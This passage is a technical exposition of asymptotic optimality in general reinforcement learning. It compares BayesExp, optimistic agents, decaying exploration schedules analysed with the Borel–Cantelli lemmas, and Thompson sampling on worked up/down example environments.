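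The recorded tosses do not get around part 1, because the gap in $\mu$ still reopens before every full block. Under geometric discounting, a deterministic policy can therefore explore forever and learn every deterministic computable environment in the weak sense, but it cannot make the gap stay closed in all of them.

### BayesExp: exploring when there is enough to learn

A model that is merely consistent with the history is of little use in a stochastic environment. A model in which a biased coin sets each reward to 1 or 0 is consistent with every sequence of ones and zeros, so the agent would never discard it. Lattimore and Hutter left the stochastic case open and conjectured that adding exploration to AIXI would make it weakly optimal.

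AIXI needs the addition because it stops exploring by itself, which Orseau named the "good enough effect". Leike proves this with an environment $\mu'$ in which one action always gives a reward of 1/2 and the other starts an unrewarded detour lasting nearly the whole effective horizon. Suppose a Bayesian agent took the detour infinitely often. Its true value at those moments would go to zero, and so would its expected value, since a Bayesian agent learns to predict the results of its own policy. But $\mu'$ is deterministic, so the agent's belief in it never falls below the prior probability $w(\mu')$, and the agent can always expect at least $w(\mu')/2$ from the safe action. So it must eventually stop taking the detour. In an environment where the detour later leads to a reward of 1, the agent never discovers this and stays 1/2 below the optimum.

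In *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, Lattimore carried out the repair with an agent called BayesExp. It measures what an experiment would teach it by the expected information gain,

$$\sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi),$$

where $w(\nu \mid h_{<t})$ is the agent's current belief in environment $\nu$ and $\xi$ is the mixture of all environments weighted by those beliefs. The KL divergence measures how far the predictions of $\nu$ differ from those of the mixture, for the actions under consideration. A coin that is fair in every environment yields no information gain, however unpredictable it is. This matters because, as Leike notes, an agent that simply seeks unpredictable observations gets distracted by noise.

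BayesExp also has a threshold $\varepsilon_t$ that falls to zero over time. At step $t$ it computes the largest expected information gain of any policy over the next $m$ steps, where $m$ is the number of steps that carry all but a share $\varepsilon_t$ of the remaining weight. If this gain exceeds $\varepsilon_t$, the agent follows the most informative policy for all $m$ steps. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal action and checks again. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, compares the method favourably with random exploration because BayesExp explores when it expects to find something.

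The environments $\mu$ and $\nu$ illustrate this schedule. Suppose $\mu$ has half of the prior, the version of $\nu$ that starts at step $T$ has a share of $1/(2T(T+1))$, and the threshold is $1/\sqrt{t}$ bits. If a test at step 1,000 brings no reward, it eliminates every version with $T$ up to 1,000 and leaves about a thousandth of the agent's belief on the later ones. Testing those would yield about 0.01 bits, so the agent waits until about step 9,400, when the threshold has fallen that low. If that test brings no reward either, the next ones come at around step 430,000 and step 450 million. The agent never stops testing, because it always has some belief in untested versions and the threshold keeps falling.

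The weak result also holds in stochastic environments, provided $H_t(1-\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ grows more slowly than $t$ and the horizon does not shrink over time. The first condition ensures that exploration takes up a vanishing share of the steps up to $t$. If the prior has finite entropy, the agent can expect to gain only a finite amount of information over its lifetime. Each exploration phase up to step $t$ has an expected gain of at least $\varepsilon_t$, so the number of phases is at most of the order of $1/\varepsilon_t$, and each lasts at most $H_t(1-\varepsilon_t)$ steps. The product of these two bounds limits the total exploration time, up to a constant factor. A suitable threshold $\varepsilon_t$ exists whenever the horizon grows more slowly than time.

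With a fixed rule for ties, BayesExp is deterministic, because the history determines its beliefs and those beliefs determine the information gain. Its gap in $\mu$ therefore reopens at each test, as the impossibility theorem requires. Inq, the strongly optimal agent of Cohen and colleagues, also uses information gain, but to set a probability of exploring.

Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, consider phases of pure exploration irrational. If one option is sure to return between 0.7 and 0.8 and another between 0 and 0.3, an agent has no reason to find out exactly how bad the second is, but an agent that seeks information may do so anyway. BayesExp is also wasteful in the example above. Its exploration phase at step 9,400 lasts 44 steps, and it plays down in every step because each additional down tests one more version of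 $\nu$, even though the first three settle almost everything.

The objection is strongest when the agent already knows a lot. For any neglected action, the class of all computable environments nearly always contains a program that fits the history and gives that action a reward of 1, so the agent can rule out the best case for only a few options.

### Optimism in a finite class

Sunehag and Hutter's alternative is an optimistic agent. The 2012 version starts with a finite class $\mathcal{M}$ of deterministic environments that includes the true one. It picks the environment with the highest optimal value among those consistent with the history, and follows the optimal policy for it. When an observation contradicts the chosen environment, the agent discards that environment and picks again.

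The agent either gets what it hoped for or learns something. There are finitely many environments to discard, so after some step $T$ the choice $\nu^*$ never changes and never meets a contradiction. From then on the policy $\pi$ earns in the true environment $\mu$ exactly what $\nu^*$ predicts. Since $\nu^*$ had the highest optimal value among the remaining environments, and $\mu$ is one of them,

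$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) = V^{*}_{\nu^*}(h_{<t}) \;\ge\; V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \qquad\text{for every } t \ge T.$$

No policy can exceed the optimal value, so the gap is exactly zero from step $T$ onwards. The agent may never identify the true environment, but any remaining mistake in its beliefs does not reduce the value it achieves. The proof uses geometric discounting, under which a plan that was best at one step stays best later unless the agent receives new evidence.

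This is more than strong asymptotic optimality asks for, and the policy is deterministic. There is even a bound on the number of errors. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ in at most

$$|\mathcal{M}|\,\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}$$

steps, because a large gap can occur only shortly before a contradiction. For 1,001 environments, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 23,000 steps in an infinite life.

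Suppose the 1,001 environments are $\mu$, which is the true one, and the versions of $\nu$ for $T = 1$ to 1,000. The optimist begins with three downs, because the highest return possible is in the version with $T = 1$. The third down rules out that version, but in the version with $T = 2$ the very next down would earn a reward of 1. When it doesn't, the same holds for $T = 3$, and so on. The agent plays 1,002 downs in a row before it changes to up for good. A single test of three downs starting at step 1,001 would have ruled out all 1,000 versions of $\nu$.

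If the class contained every version of $\nu$, there would always be one that offered a reward one step away. The optimist would therefore play down forever in $\mu$, earn nothing and stay 1/2 below the optimum, so it would fail even the weak standard.

For stochastic environments, the agent discards an environment when the probability that environment assigns to the history falls below a fraction $z$ of the highest probability assigned by any environment in the class. With probability at least $1 - z(|\mathcal{M}|-1)$, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a step after which the gap stays below $\varepsilon$. For 101 environments and $z = 0.0001$, this probability is at least 99%. The guarantee can fail because an unlucky history can make the agent discard the true environment. A smaller $z$ lowers this risk, but the agent then keeps wrong environments for longer. Strictly speaking, this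 guarantee falls short of the strong standard, which requires probability 1.

*The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) gives a different algorithm for a finite class of $N$ arbitrary environments. With high probability, the algorithm is nearly optimal in all but $O(N \log^2 N)$ steps. The paper also proves a matching lower bound.

### Optimism in larger classes

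Sunehag and Hutter extended their 2012 result to infinite classes that are compact. In such a class, for any chosen accuracy, every environment is that close to one of finitely many representatives, whatever the history and the policy. Markov decision processes with a fixed number of states are an example. If a fixed error $\varepsilon$ is acceptable, the agent can run the finite algorithm on enough representatives.

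To bring the gap below every $\varepsilon$ in turn, the agent must also keep every environment that lies within a certain radius of the plausible ones. The theorem requires this radius to shrink to zero while the true environment stays inside it with some probability $p$, and the guarantee then holds with probability $p$. It also requires the likelihood of each environment, relative to the true one, to converge over time.

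The versions of $\nu$ do not form a compact class. For any two of them, one rewards a run of downs that the other does not, so they are as far apart as two environments can be, and no finite subset comes close to all of them. The class of all computable environments contains them and is not compact either. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag found that compactness is also a key criterion for whether a uniform bound on the number of errors exists.

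For countable classes that are not compact, the 2015 paper gives the optimist a finite working set and adds new environments slowly. The designer chooses a budget $N(t)$ that grows without limit but more slowly than $t$. The agent adds the next environment from the list only when it has had fewer than $N(t)$ surprises, and it never adds more than $N(t)$ environments in total. Every environment, including the true one, eventually enters the set. After the true one enters, each error is associated with a contradiction or a newly added environment, and both become rare. The agent is therefore weakly asymptotically optimal in any countable class of deterministic environments, without exploration phases or a list of coin tosses. Sunehag and Hutter state the theorem for an agent that values only its next reward and explain how to extend it to other geometric discount functions.

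A slower budget means fewer errors in the long run, but the agent takes longer to add the true environment and never knows when it has done so. For countable classes of stochastic environments, Sunehag and Hutter could not show that the average number of errors tends to zero for the version they studied, because a newly added environment can disrupt the agent's behaviour for an unpredictable time. They left this case open for optimistic agents, although BayesExp was already known to be weakly asymptotically optimal there.

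## How exploration can become ever rarer and never end

To succeed in both $\mu$ and $\nu$, a policy has to keep playing full blocks of downs forever while its loss in $\mu$ goes to zero. As Cohen and colleagues point out, a stochastic policy can let its exploration probability go to zero and still explore infinitely often. Whether it does depends on how fast the probability falls, and the two Borel–Cantelli lemmas give the threshold.

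### The Borel–Cantelli lemmas

Let $A_1, A_2, A_3, \ldots$ be a list of events, for example "the agent explores at step $t$". The first lemma concerns events whose probabilities have a finite sum. With probability 1, only finitely many of them happen:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} P(A_t) < \infty \;\Longrightarrow\; P(A_t \text{ happens infinitely often}) = 0 .$$

The second lemma concerns independent events whose probabilities have an infinite sum. With probability 1, infinitely many of them happen:

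$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} P(A_t) = \infty \text{ and the } A_t \text{ are independent} \;\Longrightarrow\; P(A_t \text{ happens infinitely often}) = 1 .$$

Both proofs are short. The chance that any event happens from step $n$ onwards is at most the sum of the probabilities from $n$ onwards, and if the whole sum is finite, this remainder goes to zero as $n$ grows. For the second lemma, independence lets us multiply the chances that the events do not happen. Since $1-x \le e^{-x}$,

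$$P(\text{no event from step } n \text{ onwards}) = \prod_{t=n}^{\infty}\bigl(1-P(A_t)\bigr) \le \exp\Bigl(-\sum_{t=n}^{\infty}P(A_t)\Bigr) = 0 .$$

This holds for every $n$, so with probability 1 there is no last event.

Suppose an agent explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, independently each time. The sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \ldots$ is infinite, so the agent explores infinitely often, even though the probability goes to zero. The chance that it does not explore between steps 1,001 and 1,000,000 is 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.1%. If it explored with probability $1/t^2$ instead, the sum would be finite, and the chance that it never explored again after step 1,000 would be 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%.

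The second lemma can fail without independence. Harvard's *Unit 9*, the notes for a 2026 probability course, gives a counterexample that we can turn into an agent. Before its first step, the agent draws one random number $U$ between 0 and 1, and it explores at step $t$ whenever $U \le 1/t$. Before $U$ is drawn, the chance of exploring at step $t$ is again $1/t$. But if $U$ is 0.01, the agent explores at each of the first 100 steps and never afterwards. With probability 1 the agent eventually stops exploring, so to keep exploring it needs new randomness as it goes along.

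A learning agent's decisions to explore can't be assumed to be fully independent, because what it learns at one step may change how likely it is to explore at the next. In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) handled this with an extended lemma that replaces each probability with the probability given the history so far. With probability 1, infinitely many of the events happen exactly when these conditional probabilities have an infinite sum. In the example with a single random number, the conditional probability drops to zero after the first step without exploration.

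### Three downs in a row

In the up/down environments, an agent can explore infinitely often and still miss the reward in $\nu$, because with $\gamma = 0.9$ that reward requires three downs in a row. Suppose the agent normally plays whichever action has given the highest reward so far, starting with up, and plays the other one with probability $p_t$ at step $t$. Until it finds the reward, it explores by playing down.

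With $p_t = 1/t$, the chance of three downs starting at step $t$ is about $1/t^3$. The expected number of such blocks from step 10 onwards is

$$\sum_{t=10}^{\infty}\frac{1}{t(t+1)(t+2)} = \frac{1}{2\cdot 10\cdot 11} = \frac{1}{220}.$$

The chance that the agent ever plays one cannot exceed this expected number. In the version of $\nu$ with $T = 10$, the agent therefore never finds the reward with probability at least 219/220. With $T = 1{,}000$, its chance of ever finding the reward is at most one in two million, even though it plays infinitely many single downs.

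If the probability falls more slowly, as $p_t = t^{-1/3}$, the chance of three downs from step $t$ is about $1/t$. The blocks that start at steps 3, 6, 9 and so on don't overlap, so they are independent, and their probabilities have an infinite sum. The second lemma therefore applies, and the agent plays infinitely many full blocks.

By the same reasoning, $p_t = t^{-1/m}$ decreases slowly enough for blocks of $m$ steps. This schedule fails if a lock needs $m+1$ steps, because the chance of $m+1$ downs in a row is about $t^{-(m+1)/m}$, which has a finite sum. With $p_t = 1/\ln t$, the chance of $m$ downs in a row is about $1/(\ln t)^m$. Any fixed power of $\ln t$ eventually grows more slowly than $t$, so the sum is infinite for every $m$, and this one schedule works for blocks of every fixed length. If there are more than two actions and the agent explores by picking one at random, the chance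 of any particular sequence falls by a constant factor, but the sum is still infinite.

The schedules compare as follows at step one million. The fourth column assumes that the reward in $\nu$ first becomes available at that step.

| Exploration probability $p_t$ | Its value at step one million | Gap in $\mu$ | Steps until an even chance of finding the reward in $\nu$ | Runs of downs that recur for ever |
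|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/t^2$ | $10^{-12}$ | almost 0 | never reached | none |
| $1/t$ | 0.000001 | 0.0000005 | never reached | single downs |
| $t^{-1/3}$ | 0.01 | 0.005 | about 1 million | up to three |
| $1/\ln t$ | 0.072 | 0.036 | about 2,000 | any fixed length |
| constant 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | about 800 | any fixed length |

Reducing exploration more slowly helps the agent find rewards sooner, but it gives up more reward while exploring. Singh and colleagues describe the same trade-off between the two families of policy they study. Persistent exploration keeps the agent adaptable but prevents its actions from converging. If exploration instead fades over time, the actions can converge to the best ones, but the agent adapts ever more slowly.

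The guarantee for blocks of any length also allows very long waits. With an exploration rate of $1/\ln t$ and a reward that takes eleven downs to unlock, the agent doesn't have an even chance of finding the reward until around step $10^{17}$.

### What happens to the value

In $\mu$, the agent's only loss comes from its future downs. At step $k$ it plays down with probability $p_k$ whatever has happened before, so the gap at step $t$ is half the discounted average of the future exploration probabilities:

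$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) = \frac12\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\frac{\gamma_k}{\Gamma_t}\,p_k \;\le\; \frac{p_t}{2} .$$

The inequality holds because the probabilities never rise. As $p_t$ goes to zero, the value goes to 1/2 on every history, including those with many full blocks. Suppose the agent with $p_t = t^{-1/3}$ has just played two downs at around step one million. The chance that it plays a third is still 1%, so its value is still 0.495. If it does play a third, it loses some reward, but its value from the next step onwards is again 0.495.

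In $\nu$, the history is the same as in $\mu$ until the agent completes a full block at step $T$ or later. With $p_t = t^{-1/3}$ or $p_t = 1/\ln t$, this happens at some finite step with probability 1. The last down of the block gives a reward of 1, so down becomes the agent's normal action and up its exploratory one. An exploratory up loses half a reward, as an exploratory down does in $\mu$, so the gap is again at most $p_t/2$. Before the agent discovers the reward, the gap may be 0.3 or more for a very long time, but that time is finite, and strong asymptotic optimality only requires the gap to tend to 0.

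So the agent meets the strong standard in $\mu$ and in every version of $\nu$, which no deterministic policy can do.

### Why the agent should not commit to a block

Getting three downs in a row from separate random choices looks wasteful. By step one million, an agent with $p_t = t^{-1/3}$ has explored about 15,000 times but completed only about 14 blocks of three downs. If it instead started a block with probability $1/t$ and always finished it, it could complete the same number of blocks in about 43 exploratory steps.

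Randomising when a block starts keeps the gap small only until the block begins. After the first down, the agent is certain to play two more, which carry 0.19 of the remaining weight, so its value in $\mu$ drops to about 0.405 and the gap rises to 0.095. The agent starts infinitely many blocks, so the gap returns to this size infinitely often and the policy is not strongly asymptotically optimal. Longer blocks produce a larger gap, about 0.445 one step into a committed run of 22 downs.

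The exploring policy of Lattimore and Hutter has this defect because it must finish every block it starts. Inside a block it chooses actions by coin toss and earns only about half the usual reward in $\mu$, so as the blocks lengthen, the gap early in a block approaches 1/4. The policy is therefore not strongly optimal, even though it is randomised.

Under geometric discounting, every strongly optimal policy has to avoid such commitments. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a chance $q$ of playing down at the next step lowers the value in $\mu$ by at least $0.05q$. If the gap to the optimal value goes to zero, $q$ must too, even at steps that follow one or two downs, so the agent has to become more and more likely to abandon each block it begins.

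The agent can, however, be much more likely to continue a block than to start one. Suppose it starts a block with probability $(\ln t)^2/t$ and, after one or two downs, continues with probability $1/\ln t$. The chance of a full block starting at step $t$ is then about $1/t$, as with the schedule $t^{-1/3}$, and all the probabilities still go to zero. But by step one million the agent has spent only about 1,000 steps exploring, compared with 15,000 under $t^{-1/3}$.

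Cohen and colleagues built their agent Inq on the same principle. To complete an exploratory plan of $m$ steps, which they call an expedition, Inq has to choose it at random $m$ separate times. They grant that this may seem inefficient, but argue that if an agent were forced to finish long expeditions, its value would "plummet infinitely often".

### Situations too rare for any schedule

The schedule $1/\ln t$ works in $\mu$ and $\nu$ because the agent can unlock the reward at any time. Other environments allow this only at certain moments. Cohen and colleagues (2020) warn that exploration at rate $1/t$ may miss features of an environment that show up only once every $2^t$ steps, and that schedules that decay more slowly can miss still rarer ones.

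For example, suppose both environments have a light that comes on at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The light has no effect in $\mu$. In $\nu$, from step $T$ onwards, a single down while the light is on makes every later down give a reward of 1. An exploration rate of $1/t$ can still fail here, even though no run of downs is needed.

But the agent explores at the lighting at step $2^k$ with probability $1/2^k$, and these probabilities have a finite sum. By the first lemma, it explores under the light only finitely often. From step 1,024 onwards, the expected number of such explorations is

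$$\frac{1}{1{,}024}+\frac{1}{2{,}048}+\frac{1}{4{,}096}+\ldots = \frac{1}{512}.$$

If $T = 1{,}024$, the agent has at least a 99.8% chance of never finding the reward. Between lightings it goes on playing down infinitely often, to no effect. Each time the light comes on, the best policy would play down once for nothing and then collect 1 at every step, which is worth 0.9. The agent's value is about 0.5, so the gap keeps returning to 0.4. (The weak standard does not register this failure, because the lightings are so rare that the average gap still goes to zero.)

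An agent that explores with probability $1/\ln t$ does find this reward, because its chance of exploring at step $2^k$ is about $1.44/k$, and these chances have an infinite sum. If we move the lightings to steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, squaring the step number each time, the chance halves from one lighting to the next and the sum is finite again.

The same trick defeats any fixed schedule that falls to zero. If we delay the $k$th lighting until the exploration probability is at most $1/2^k$, the expected total number of explorations under the light is at most 1. This environment is computable if the schedule is. An uncomputable schedule would not help either, at least if its probabilities never rise, because the environment can depend on the whole history. It can count how often the agent has been choosing down and switch on the light when that has become rare enough.

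A constant exploration probability solves the problem with the light, because the agent then explores in every situation that keeps recurring. But it also leaves a permanent gap between the agent's value and the optimal value in $\mu$. Kim and Lee accept this gap in return for a guarantee of nearly optimal play.

### Exploring according to what is left to learn

The schedules fail here because they depend on the number of steps elapsed. By the time the light has come on twenty times, more than half a million steps have passed. An agent exploring at rate $1/t$ has almost stopped exploring by then, although it has had only twenty chances to learn what the light does.

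Singh and colleagues instead have the agent pick a random action with probability $c/n$ in a state it has visited $n$ times, where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. If the lit steps count as one state, the agent explores at the $k$th lighting with probability $c/k$. These probabilities sum to infinity however many steps lie between lightings, so the agent never stops exploring under the light.

Counting visits also removes the difficulty with blocks when the agent can see how far it has got. Suppose an environment displays the number of downs the agent has just played, and three in a row always open the lock. After one down the agent is in a state it has seldom visited, so it is fairly likely to explore again, and after two downs it is even more likely to. If the lock never opened, the agent would return to each of these states and try every action there infinitely often. It therefore opens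 the lock with probability 1, even though the exploration probability in each state falls as fast as $1/n$.

Singh and colleagues prove that in a Markov decision process with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, the agent tries every action infinitely often in every state. In a general environment, the agent does not know which moments count as the same situation. The relevant feature might be a light, whether the step number is prime, or a pattern in the last hundred observations. If the agent treats every history as a separate state, every visit is a first visit, so it always explores with probability $c$. If it treats all histories as one state, the number of visits equals the number of steps, so its probability of exploring again depends only on the time step.

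The exploration probability must therefore depend on how much the agent still expects to learn, given its beliefs about the environment. Cohen and colleagues observed in 2020 that information-based strategies are among the few known methods for learning general environments. The extended Borel–Cantelli lemma suggests why they can work. If the agent kept expecting to gain information from a recurring situation, its chance of exploring there would keep returning to some fixed level or higher. These chances would sum to infinity, so the agent would explore there infinitely often and eventually have little left to learn. Its chance of exploring then falls because it has learned, however long that took. In the example of the light, such an agent would explore readily the first few times the light came on, even if millions of steps passed in between, and hardly at all in the dark.

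## Thompson sampling, which is optimal in mean but not strongly

In Thompson sampling, an agent draws one environment at random, with probability equal to its current belief in that environment, and acts for a while as if it were the true one. This ties the agent's exploration to its beliefs without requiring it to measure information. William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses between levers with unknown payoffs. In 2016 Leike and colleagues extended it to any countable class of stochastic environments. They proved that it is asymptotically optimal in mean and gave an example in which it is not strongly asymptotically optimal.

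### Drawing an environment and acting on it

At step $t$ the agent draws an environment $\rho$ with probability $w(\rho \mid h_{<t})$. It follows an optimal policy for $\rho$ for $H_t(1-\varepsilon_t)$ steps and then draws again. These steps carry all but a share $\varepsilon_t$ of the remaining discount weight. The designer chooses $\varepsilon_t$, which must fall to zero as $t$ grows. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent follows the policy for 22 steps when $\varepsilon_t$ is 0.1, 44 when it is 0.01 and 66 when it is 0.001.

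A Bayes-optimal agent averages over environments to find the single policy with the highest expected reward. As Leike, Lattimore and colleagues point out in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, Thompson sampling averages over optimal policies instead. A Thompson sampling agent that assigns 1% probability to an environment follows the optimal policy for that environment in about 1% of its draws, even if a Bayes-optimal agent would never take that gamble.

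In the up/down environments, with the prior from the BayesExp example, suppose the agent is in $\mu$ and last tested a full block of downs at step 1,000. It has about 0.1% of its belief on untested versions of $\nu$. It plays up if it draws $\mu$ or a version whose reward becomes available only much later, and down if it draws an untested version whose reward should already be available. At step 10,000 the chance of a draw that makes it play down is 0.09%, and with 44-step blocks the agent has an even chance of testing again by about step 35,000. The chance per draw does not shrink while the agent waits, so another test comes with probability 1. Each test leaves less belief on the remaining versions, so the next one usually takes longer to come.

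### Why the expected gap goes to zero

Leike explains the result through three cases in which the agent draws the wrong environment $\rho$ instead of the true environment $\mu$. If $\rho$'s optimal policy also does well in $\mu$, the agent loses nothing. If $\rho$ has a higher optimal value than $\mu$, the agent earns less than $\rho$ predicts and lowers its belief in $\rho$. If $\rho$ has a lower optimal value, the agent may learn nothing by following $\rho$'s policy, because $\mu$ may behave just as $\rho$ predicts under that policy. But the agent sometimes draws an environment whose policy is good in $\mu$, and the higher rewards then lower its belief in $\rho$.

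This argument is not hard to make rigorous for deterministic environments. In stochastic environments, a low reward may be due to chance, so the general proof uses a different argument.

The agent's beliefs settle down over time. Its current belief in an environment equals the average of its possible beliefs after the next step, weighted by how likely it thinks each observation is. If the agent expected its belief to rise, it should have raised it already. The beliefs therefore form a martingale, and because they lie between 0 and 1, they converge with probability 1. After some step, a finite set of environments therefore holds nearly all of the agent's belief, and the belief in each of them stays above some positive number $w_{\min}$.

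The true environment belongs to this set. When $\mu$ generates the observations, the reciprocal $1/w(\mu \mid h_{<t})$ is also a nonnegative martingale, so it converges to a finite number. The belief in $\mu$ therefore cannot go to zero. The chance that it ever falls to a tenth of its prior value is at most 10%.

Next, the agent learns to predict the results of its own behaviour. The proof measures disagreement between two environments by their total variation distance $D$, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any future event. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 implies that the distance between $\mu$ and the agent's mixture $\xi$ goes to zero for the policy $\pi$ that the agent is following. Leike and colleagues use it to show that the same is true on average over the agent's beliefs. In every true environment, the expected value of

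$$F^{\pi}(h_{<t}) = \sum_{\rho} w(\rho \mid h_{<t})\, D(\rho^{\pi}, \xi^{\pi} \mid h_{<t})$$

goes to zero, where $\rho^{\pi}$ stands for the probabilities of future histories when $\pi$ acts in $\rho$. So nearly all of the belief ends up on environments that agree closely with $\mu$ about what will happen under the agent's own policy.

Accurate predictions about the agent's own policy would not be enough, because a Bayes-optimal agent also makes these and can still be quite wrong about actions it never takes. Thompson sampling differs because it draws environments at random, and each environment in the finite set has a probability of at least $w_{\min}$ of being drawn next. A horizon that starts in the middle of one block may run into the next, so the proof uses the case where the agent draws the same environment twice in a row, which has probability at least $w_{\min}^2$. If $\rho$ and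 $\mu$ disagreed by $d$ about the results of that environment's optimal policy, they would disagree by at least $w_{\min}^2 d$ about the results of the agent's actual policy. With $w_{\min} = 0.1$, agreement to within 0.0001 about the actual policy guarantees agreement to within 0.01 about each of these optimal policies.

It follows that, for a typical draw $\rho$ at a late step, $\rho$ and $\mu$ assign almost the same value to $\mu$'s optimal policy and also to $\rho$'s. If $\eta$ bounds both differences, then

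$$V^{*}_{\mu} = V^{\pi^*_\mu}_{\mu} \;\le\; V^{\pi^*_\mu}_{\rho} + \eta \;\le\; V^{\pi^*_\rho}_{\rho} + \eta \;\le\; V^{\pi^*_\rho}_{\mu} + 2\eta .$$

The middle inequality holds because no policy beats $\pi^*_\rho$ in $\rho$. The value of the agent's policy is therefore within $2\eta$ of the best possible in $\mu$, unless the agent has made one of the increasingly unlikely bad draws. Since the gap is never more than 1, its expectation goes to zero.

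The theorem holds for every discount function and gives no rate of convergence. It does not require the agent to identify the true environment, and in the example above the agent never rules out the versions of $\nu$ that start later. Leike and colleagues mention an application to multi-player games. If every player uses Thompson sampling and the class each player considers includes the environment that the others create, play converges to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing policy alone.

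### The gap after the first exploratory step

Bad draws can happen infinitely often even though their probability goes to zero. Leike and colleagues show this in Example 6, which assumes geometric discounting. In environment $\nu_\infty$, action $\beta$ normally gives a reward of 1/2, and action $\alpha$ starts an unrewarded detour. Environment $\nu_k$ is the same except that, from step $k$ onwards, taking $\alpha$ twice in a row leads to a better reward.

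Suppose the agent is in $\nu_\infty$. Until it takes $\alpha$ twice after step $k$, it has no evidence against $\nu_k$, so its belief in $\nu_k$ is at least as high as at the start. Each draw is then $\nu_k$ with at least a fixed probability, so the agent eventually takes the detour with probability 1. The detour rules out every version that has already started, but not the later ones, so the agent takes it infinitely often.

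After the first $\alpha$, the best action in $\nu_\infty$ is to turn back with $\beta$, which gives no reward at that step and 1/2 at every later step. This is worth $\gamma/2$. But the agent is certain to choose $\alpha$ again, because any environment whose optimal policy begins the detour has an optimal policy that continues it, and the agent is still following its draw. It goes unpaid for at least two steps, so its value is at most $\gamma^2/2$. The gap is at least

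$$\frac{\gamma}{2}-\frac{\gamma^2}{2} = \frac{\gamma-\gamma^2}{2},$$

which for $\gamma = 0.9$ is $0.45 - 0.405 = 0.045$. With probability 1 the gap returns to at least this size infinitely often, so Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal.

The loss can be much larger. When the agent draws a version of $\nu$ in the up/down environment $\mu$, the third unrewarded down refutes the draw, but the agent does not draw again until the block ends. An optimal policy for $\nu$ keeps playing down after a full block, so the agent plays down for all 22 steps of a 22-step block. The gap therefore reaches 0.445, as in a committed 22-step run, and approaches 1/2 as the blocks lengthen. This is compatible with optimality in mean because the agent is unlikely to be in such a block at any given late step.

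### Drawing again at every step

Leike and colleagues expected, but did not prove, that under strong assumptions about the discount function an agent could achieve strong optimality by resampling the environment at every step. The agent would no longer commit to an exploratory plan, so after taking the action down once in $\mu$, it would probably draw $\mu$ and return to up.

The repair works for $\mu$ and the versions of $\nu$, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and the same prior. If the agent last completed a test at step $s$, the chance that a draw makes it play down is at most about $1/s$ from then on, so the gap in $\mu$ is at most about $1/(2s)$. This chance does not vanish before the next test, so with probability 1 the agent eventually plays three downs in a row, which moves $s$ to a later step and shrinks the bound on the gap. In $\nu$, one of these tests finds the reward, and every environment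 the agent still believes in then has the same best action.

The repaired agent is extremely slow because it must make three unlikely draws in a row. After a test at step 1,000, it needs about a billion steps on average to complete another test, whereas an agent with 44-step blocks would test again at around step 50,000. Leike says that drawing at every step is very inefficient in practice.

Two results for smaller classes are consistent with the conjecture. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun (2010) showed that, if the agent draws at every step, its action probabilities converge to those of the optimal policy. They assumed a finite class and two conditions that Leike and colleagues consider quite strong. Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal (2024), in *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes*, proved that the gap goes to zero with probability 1 for an agent that draws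 at every step from a finite set of models. They assumed that all parts of the state space stay within reach, which rules out traps, and that experience can distinguish the models. The agent's belief in the true model then converges to 1, and the expected gap shrinks exponentially. But a finite set cannot contain every version of $\nu$, and the general problem is hard because there are always more versions to test.

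### Whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal

The 2016 paper and Leike's thesis both leave open whether Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal. But Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the 2016 paper had shown it to be weakly optimal in all computable environments. In 2020 Cohen and colleagues described the agent the same way, in a paper that defines weak optimality as convergence of the average gap with probability 1. Both papers rely on the 2016 one and give no proof of their own. The 2016 theorem doesn't support the claim, because it establishes optimality in mean, which does not imply weak optimality. Perhaps Cohen and colleagues were using "weak" for any standard weaker than strong optimality.

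The policy's definition does not guarantee weak optimality in every countable class, because it requires only that $\varepsilon_t$ fall to zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a designer could choose $\varepsilon_t = 0.9^{t^2}$. A block that begins at step $t$ then lasts about $t^2$ steps, far more than the agent has already taken. Suppose the class contains only $\mu$ and the versions of $\nu$, and the agent is in $\mu$. It draws an untested version of $\nu$ infinitely often, and each time it chooses down until the block ends, when its average gap is close to 1/2. The agent is still optimal in mean, because these draws become ever less likely.

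If the blocks lengthen slowly, the tests take up a vanishing share of the agent's time in $\mu$, and the average gap there goes to zero. These papers do not prove that slow growth is enough in all computable environments.

### Recoverability and regret

To bound regret, Leike and colleagues have to exclude traps, which they do by requiring the environment to be recoverable. Formally, this means that

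$$\sup_{\pi}\left|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\mu}_{\mu}\!\left[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\right]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\!\left[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\right]\right| \;\to\; 0 \qquad\text{as } t\to\infty .$$

Both terms are averages of the best value still available at step $t$, one after optimal behaviour up to that point and the other after following $\pi$. The difference must tend to zero even for the worst $\pi$.

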